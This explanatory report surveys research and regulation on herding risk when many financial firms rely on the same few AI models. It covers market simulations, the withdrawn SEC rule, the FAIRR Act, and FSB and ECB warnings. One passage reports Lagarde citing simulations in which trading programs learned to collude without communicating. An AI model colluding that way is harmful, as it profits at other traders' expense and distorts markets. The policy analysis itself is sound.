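One possible remedy for reliance on one or two models is to use more of them. At a conference session that the Atlanta Fed published as *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), Hariom Tatsat of the bank Barclays called using several vendors a "no-brainer" for high-stakes work. Ross and colleagues argue that this "does not address the dominant driver", which they take to be capability, because every firm wants the most capable model it can get and the most capable models behave most alike. But their experiments cannot settle whether using several models would help, because each simulated market contained only one language model at a time.

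Using different data might reduce herding more than using different vendors. Thierry Foucault, a finance professor at HEC Paris, told the same session that he studies a marketplace offering more than 4,000 datasets. He said that funds using the same algorithm could still receive different signals unless they all chose the same data, though he had not researched the effect on herding himself. His point fits the results of Ross and colleagues, whose models went wrong together when they all read the same false comments.

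*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) separates two problems that having more suppliers would affect differently. Kohli, an independent researcher, used share returns from 1990 to 2022 to simulate AI advisers that manage savings for many clients. The advisers form opinions about individual shares and follow automatic safety rules, such as selling when prices become volatile or when a client has lost 15 per cent.

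When one provider had about 80 per cent of use, as among consumer chatbots in September 2026, the advisers together supplied only about as many independent opinions as two investors would. This concentration did not increase market-wide selling, because the opinions mostly moved money from one share to another. The market-wide selling came from the safety rules, which made many clients' advisers sell on the same day. Spreading clients across more providers changed the severity of the worst sell-offs by only 0.2 per cent. Varying the rules' thresholds, spreading sales over several days and limiting the advisers' combined trading reduced it by 63 per cent.

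More providers did help when only one was wrong. A false signal to a provider serving 80 per cent of clients lowered the market by 1.05 per cent, compared with 0.19 per cent when that provider was one of ten of equal size. When every provider received the false signal, the market fell about 1.2 per cent regardless of how many there were. Having more providers therefore gives some protection against a faulty model, but hardly any against faulty information that reaches every model.

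Kohli also replayed past crises with AI advisers holding a tenth of the market. The shares studied originally fell 39.7 per cent in the 2020 crash, and the advisers deepened that fall by about 8.6 percentage points. The 2008 decline did not end any deeper, because the advisers sold early and began buying back before the bottom. These advisers were sets of equations, not language models. Kohli took the correlation between providers from Ross and colleagues, so the resulting estimate of two independent investors does not confirm theirs.

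Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, oppose reliance on a single model more firmly. They argue mathematically that adding more users of one base model cannot remove the risk those users share, and that authorities should limit such reliance in advance. Their figures are illustrative. Kohli's results suggest that limits on shared models would be incomplete unless authorities also considered the automatic rules that surround those models.

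### How much AI trading would it take?

Simulation results conflict on whether there is a point at which AI trading suddenly becomes dangerous. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, recorded how three language models traded in various situations, then filled a simulated market with agents that behaved the same way. After one false news report, crashes of at least 5 per cent were rare with 100 agents and certain with 300. The simulated share was so thinly traded that selling about $12 million of it over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6 per cent. Crashing a heavily traded share would take far more agents.

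The agents could also worsen a fall that began elsewhere, even without a false report. A sell-off that would have lowered the price by 9.2 per cent lowered it by 17.3 per cent when 400 agents all followed DeepSeek's model, which tended to sell when prices fell and its position was losing money. Agents following an OpenAI model, which did not trade on price changes alone, did not deepen the fall. The choice of model mattered a great deal here, in contrast to Kohli's result. Automatic halts and strict loss limits that did not depend on the language model stopped the agents from causing or deepening crashes.

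Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist and research fellow at MIT, described a much more general threshold at the Atlanta Fed session. In his simulation, AI programs that watched the whole market and adapted to one another needed only about 6 per cent of it, or even less, to start moving in step and produce "a series of rotating crises". He was speaking about work in progress, which he called "purely experimental", and did not give enough detail for anyone to check the figure. Kohli found no such tipping point between 1 and 15 per cent of the market. In Kohli's model, each extra sale moves the price by less than the one before, so selling tends to die out, and a different assumption could change the result.

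### From simulations to real markets

The simulated markets leave out much that could make matters better or worse. Ross and colleagues used a single asset whose true value they controlled, but nobody in a real market can look up a share's true value. Real traders would also change their behaviour after losing money, and some would profit by betting against a crowd of identical programs. Wang and Saxena included traders who bought whenever the price fell below the asset's true value, but kept the AI agents' behaviour fixed.

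The experiments' largest omission is the last claim in Gensler's argument, that debt turns similar trades into forced selling. Kohli's advisers sold automatically after losses, which is similar, but they worked for ordinary savers rather than heavily indebted funds. None of these simulations models a price fall that leads to a bank failure. They offer evidence that shared signals can cause mispricing or deepen a crash, but not that they can cause a financial crisis.

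The evidence from real markets is so far only indirect. Hansen and Lee wrote in March 2026 that the impacts of generative AI on markets were "yet to be seen". The precedents that researchers cite, including October 1987, August 2007 and the flash crash of May 2010, involved older kinds of program than today's AI models.

Kedrosky gave a small, recent example from prediction markets, where people bet on events. The Wall Street Journal had reported that gamblers could profit by betting that public figures would not say particular words. Within about two hours, he said, many AI-written programs were placing that bet and the profit was gone. The programs acted alike, but in doing so they corrected a mispricing. Hansen and Lee also cite a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, who used ChatGPT outages to show that investors rely on the service enough to affect trading and market outcomes. The study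 is evidence that investors in real markets depend on the same service, but not that this leads them to make the same mistakes.

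## What regulators have done

Most financial regulators supervise firms one at a time, but Gensler's warning is about many firms relying on the same model, so even a good supervisor could miss the risk. Suppose 50 banks hold the same kind of bond and share a model that will one day advise each of them to sell $2 billion worth. An examiner at one bank would find a well-tested model, a sensible selling rule and a sale too small to disturb the market. The danger is that the banks would sell $100 billion together, and none of their records would show that total.

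Supervisors use micro-prudential tools to limit risk at individual banks. They can require a bank to test a credit model before using it, or to hold enough capital to survive its own losses. Macro-prudential tools address risk across the financial system. Authorities can order all banks to build up extra capital during a boom, or test every large bank against the same hypothetical crash and add up what the banks would sell. They can also halt trading across a whole exchange.

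The companies that build the models are also hard to oversee, because most of them are not financial firms. Still, most US financial regulators have had authority over outside service providers for decades, according to *Warner, Kennedy Introduce Legislation to Require Financial Regulators to Respond* (2023), from Senator Mark Warner's office. The two exceptions it names are the regulator of credit unions and the agency that oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. But inspecting a supplier's security and reliability would not reveal whether its customers are all about to sell the same bond.

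Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) in 2010 to deal with problems that cross regulators' boundaries. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) explains that some observers believed gaps between agencies had kept regulators from responding to the dangers that built up before 2008. Gensler therefore took his warning to the right body when he addressed FSOC in December 2023.

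### What Gensler and Bailey proposed

In their 2020 paper, Gensler and Bailey recommended both micro-prudential and macro-prudential tools. Universität Hamburg lists four micro-prudential tools: mapping a firm's dependence on data, "model hygiene", buffers, and regulatory diversity. System-wide stress tests would complement them.

| Proposal | How it would work | Part of the argument it addresses |
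|---|---|---|
| Mapping of dependence | Each firm lists the models and data on which its departments rely | Whether many firms really build on the same few models |
| Model hygiene | Firms test and maintain their models | Shared mistakes |
| Buffers | Firms hold more capital or cash than they need on a normal day | Forced selling |
| Varied ways to comply | Regulators accept several kinds of model | Similar decisions, where regulation itself has encouraged them |
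| System-wide stress tests | Authorities work out how all firms would react to the same shock, such as a faulty shared model | Similar trades, and the forced selling that follows |

The natural first step is to map which firms share a model, because nobody can design a good stress test without knowing this. A bank can list only its own models, so a regulator would have to collect and compare the lists. Even a bank's own list may be incomplete if the bank buys software without knowing which base model it runs on.

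Buffers work whatever caused prices to fall. In the earlier example of forced selling, a fund with $100 million of bonds and $10 million of its own money had to sell $18 million of bonds after prices fell by 2 per cent. With $20 million of its own money, the same fund could withstand a fall of about 11 per cent before reaching its lenders' limit of 10 to 1. Axios suggested that requiring more capital might be the simplest and most effective response to AI in finance.

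The buffer helps only if the fund is free to use it. If a regulator lowered the limit to 5 to 1 and enforced it every day, the better-funded version would start at its limit. After a 2 per cent fall, it would still have to start selling at once, though it would sell $8 million rather than $18 million.

The five tools would make it less dangerous for firms to depend on a few suppliers, but none would do much to reduce the concentration of suppliers, which is the first claim in Gensler's argument.

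### The SEC's proposal of July 2023

Gensler's SEC proposed a rule on AI, but it addressed conflicts of interest rather than reliance on a few models. Brokers and investment advisers use software to predict how customers will behave. A trading app might learn, for example, that a certain kind of notification makes people trade more often, which earns the broker money whether or not it helps the customer. Swan and Appelman (2025) explain in *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals* that the rule would have required firms to evaluate such conflicts. If a firm found that its technology put the firm's interests ahead of investors', it would have had to remove the conflict or neutralise its effect.

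Such a rule would have done little to prevent herding. If a thousand advisers used the same model and honestly passed on its advice, they would have no conflict of interest, but their customers could still all buy the same shares. The SEC's authority over brokers and advisers also made it easier to regulate how they treat customers than the models that banks and insurers use. Gensler acknowledged at the time that the proposal did not solve the risk from shared models.

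Much of the opposition concerned the rule's breadth. According to *SEC Withdraws Several Proposed Regulations* (2025), the proposed rule covered any algorithm, model, "correlation matrix, or similar method or process" that served certain purposes. Read literally, this could include a spreadsheet. The Insured Retirement Institute, a trade association, objected to "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens", as 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration* reports. Two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, voted against the proposal. Peirce argued that it abandoned the SEC's usual approach of making firms disclose their conflicts and letting informed investors decide.

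The SEC announced on 12 June 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal and 13 others, effective 17 June. By then Gensler had left and Paul Atkins was chair. The SEC's notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), does not criticize the rule, and the only explanation it gives for the withdrawal is that the commission did not intend to issue final rules. To regulate in this area later, the SEC would have to publish a new proposal.

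Nine days before the withdrawal, Atkins told Congress that the SEC would give the public enough time to comment on rules and would consider how rules overlap and "how regulatory burdens build", according to Seward & Kissel's *SEC Withdraws 14 Proposed Rules Impacting Investment Advisers* (2025). These were general remarks about rulemaking, not a judgement on whether shared models could cause a crisis. The withdrawal removed a proposed protection for customers but did not change the risk of herding, because the United States had no rule against it.

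### The FAIRR Act and the current US position

In December 2023, Warner, a Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Republican, introduced the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, or FAIRR Act, in the Senate. The bill would have required FSOC to coordinate the agencies' response to AI threats and to look for gaps in their rules. It also directed FSOC to use its formal power of recommendation, under which an agency must adopt a recommended standard or explain why it will not. The bill called for a series of exercises to test defences against market disruption involving AI. FedFin's *AI Financial Risk, Rules* concluded that new AI stress tests were likely if the bill passed.

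The sponsors' public statements were mostly about deliberate misuse. Warner's office gave deepfakes as its main example and promised triple penalties for people who used AI to break SEC rules. The bill would also have made anyone using an AI model responsible for ensuring that it complied with securities law. That would deter manipulators but have little effect on herding, which may occur even when every firm obeys the law. The provisions relevant to Gensler's warning are those on regulatory gaps and test exercises, along with a mention of trading algorithms that could undermine the financial system.

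The bill did not pass, and Warner and Kennedy introduced a new version on 6 August 2026. The new bill, U.S. Congress' *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2026), went to the Senate banking committee and has not become law. According to PolicyRisk's *FAIRR Act*, the Treasury's Office of Financial Research would study how financial firms and their service providers use AI, and FSOC would have 180 days to report on the threats, including autonomous agents. If the study identified which firms use which models, it would provide a combined record that individual banks cannot produce.

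FSOC's current work on AI is more modest. PYMNTS's *Financial Stability Council Trains Its Lens on Cyberattacks and AI* describes its AI working group as looking for valuable ways for agencies to use AI and supporting discussion between government and industry about responsible adoption. FSOC also reported that agencies were exploring AI for early-warning indicators, which could help supervisors notice trouble sooner. But encouraging adoption does not show how far the whole system might depend on one model or data aggregator, which Gensler had asked the agencies to examine.

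A separate Senate bill, the AI Bubble Transparency Act, concerns the value of AI companies. It would make the Office of Financial Research collect data on the shares and debt that banks, insurers and funds hold in chip makers, data centres and AI developers, according to AIMA's *U.S. Senate Introduces AI Bubble Transparency Act*. The data would help to measure the bubble Gensler described in November 2026, but not financial firms' reliance on the same AI models.

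### The Financial Stability Board

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, has come closest to endorsing the mechanism Gensler described. Its November 2024 report, *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, warned that common models and data sources could make firms' trading, lending and pricing more closely correlated. This could amplify stress in markets and leave them short of buyers. The report added that more automation could make the problem worse.

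The Financial Stability Board (FSB) report treated dependence on a few suppliers as a vulnerability in its own right, because a disruption at one of them could affect many firms. Its list of main vulnerabilities also included cyberattacks and faulty models. The FSB said that each of these could increase systemic risk, but it did not rank them or estimate the chance of a crisis. The report therefore supports Gensler's warning that a crisis may happen, but not his description of one as "nearly unavoidable".

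The FSB also found that authorities lacked comprehensive data on how financial firms use AI, and suggested they consider ways to fill that gap. In October 2025 it followed up with possible indicators for national authorities to monitor, covering how critical a supplier's service is, how concentrated the market is, and how easily a firm could replace the supplier. These indicators are better suited to measuring the risk of an outage than the risk of herding, because a replacement supplier's model might give the same advice.

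In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026) proposed 12 "sound practices" for adopting AI, covering governance and the stages of developing and using a model. It encouraged boards and senior managers to consult them. The FSB invited comments until 22 July and planned to publish a final version later in the year for the G20 under the US presidency (Scottish Financial News, *FSB consults on sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI*, 2026).

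The FSB cannot force anyone to follow its 12 practices, but supervisors may come to use them as a yardstick when checking whether firms meet their existing obligations, according to Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* (2026). The larger limitation is that the practices are addressed to individual institutions. Every bank in a country could follow all of them and still choose the same model as its competitors, which is why Gensler thought better risk management inside firms would not be enough.

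### European warnings about AI

The European Central Bank (ECB) warned about herding in an article of May 2024, well before its recent statements on AI. It wrote that if many institutions used AI to choose investments and relied on only a few providers, supply and demand for assets "may be distorted systematically" (quoted in Finance Magnates' *ECB Sounds the Alarm on AI in Finance*). In December 2025, the Advisory Scientific Committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, also warned that similar models could make firms react to shocks in the same way and so reinforce price moves.

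Christine Lagarde, who heads the ECB and chairs the ESRB, gave a broader speech on AI in Frankfurt on 30 September 2026. *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that she discussed trading, cyberattacks and dependence on foreign suppliers. She cited simulations in which trading programs learned to collude without communicating. As in herding, several programs settle on the same behaviour, but collusion makes them money at other traders' expense, whereas herding can ruin the firms that take part.

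Lagarde also described how many users lost access to two advanced AI models at once in June 2026. A US export-control directive led the provider to suspend access to both, which abruptly cut off European users. General access to one model returned some weeks later, but the other remained available only to organisations that the US administration had vetted. This is the closest case so far to the outage in Gensler's "Her" example, though the cause was a government order and not a technical fault. A bank may therefore need a substitute for weeks, and a second American supplier might not provide one if the same order covered both suppliers.

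On 18 November 2026 the ECB published a paper on the adoption of AI in finance and the wider economy. *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026) listed dependence on outside providers among the risks, along with cyberattacks, unreliable models and threats to data privacy. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the paper found that institutions could face the same risks even when they used AI for different tasks. That fits an outage better than herding, which requires firms to make similar decisions. The paper recommended that authorities gather more information on how firms use AI, supervise the most important providers more closely, and adapt market safeguards and their own skills to the new risks.

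The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), in which the paper appeared, gave more prominence to other dangers. In the foreword, ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić wrote that AI companies' prices depended on very ambitious earnings expectations and that the companies were taking on more debt. He also listed cyber threats and "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" as operational risks. Two days later, EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026) reported that Lagarde's biggest immediate worry was cyberattacks.

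These warnings may well be right, but most of them do not confirm Gensler's claim. Criminals can use AI to break into a payment system even if banks use different models, and a collapse in AI shares is a separate risk from herding. The economist Tobias Adrian (2026) treated these subjects separately in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, a speech at the ECB's forum in Sintra in June. He asked first whether the rise in AI companies' valuations was a source of systemic risk and then how AI was changing finance itself, and only the second question concerns herding.

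### How widely firms use and share AI

Lagarde's speech and the ECB paper included figures on AI adoption. Officials and industry speakers gave other figures at meetings of Eurofi, a European forum on financial regulation, and these appear in Eurofi's *How will AI transform financial services* (2025) and *Scaling AI in the EU financial sector* (2026).

| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Significant euro-area banks using generative AI | Nearly 9 in 10 | The Brussels Times |
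| Asset managers giving AI full or partial autonomy over investment advice or trades, 2026 | 5% | The Brussels Times |
| Firms worldwide using AI | About 40% in 2024, 54% in 2025 | Eurofi |
| EU enterprises in all industries using at least one AI technology, 2025 | About 20% | EconoTimes |
| AI uses in UK finance with some automated decision-making | More than half | Eurofi |
| AI uses in UK finance that rely on outside providers | About a third | Eurofi |

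The surveys used different definitions and asked different groups, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, the top two rows suggest that finance has adopted AI much faster than it has handed decisions over to it. A bank counts towards the nine in ten even if it only uses a chatbot to summarise documents, which does not contribute to herding in the bond market. The industry speaker who gave the worldwide figures said most use was still in back and middle offices, away from customers and trading, although this was starting to change.

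The 5 per cent figure probably understates AI's influence on investments. If fund managers make the final decision but usually accept a model's recommendation, their trades could be almost as similar to one another as those of autonomous programs.

In November 2025 the ECB published findings from 13 workshops with banks, which count against the idea that banks all rely on the same few models (ECB 2025). Most banks in the sample had built their own models for credit decisions and fraud detection, but they tended to run them on cloud companies' computers. Banks that used the same cloud company could all lose service if it failed, even if their models were different. Their models could also make similar mistakes if they had been trained on similar data.

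Gensler's warning depends most on how many firms use the same model for the same kind of decision, and none of these figures measures that. For instance, about a third of British AI uses rely on outside providers, but those providers could be hundreds of small suppliers or three large ones.

### Binding rules for shared providers

Europe and Britain have binding rules for technology suppliers. Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience* describes two of them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets requirements for managing risks from computer systems and outside suppliers. Britain's regime for critical third parties gives regulators direct oversight of companies whose failure could disrupt several financial institutions. These laws narrow the gap Gensler described by letting financial authorities look beyond the firms they normally supervise.

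Regulators' rules for technology suppliers aim to keep services running. A supplier can secure its systems, prepare for failures and recover quickly, and its model may still give every customer the same bad advice. Stricter oversight might even lead banks towards the few suppliers that can afford to comply, which would make outages rarer but more serious. Experiments have also not clearly linked similar trading to a shared supplier, so rules for suppliers may be the wrong way to tackle herding.

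The Bank of England has also discussed concentration with the industry through its AI Consortium. According to meeting minutes cited by Raconteur, members considered how reliance on a few providers could affect market stability. They attributed the concentration to underlying features of the AI business. If they are right, supervisors can prepare for the failure of a large supplier but should not expect many more large suppliers to emerge.
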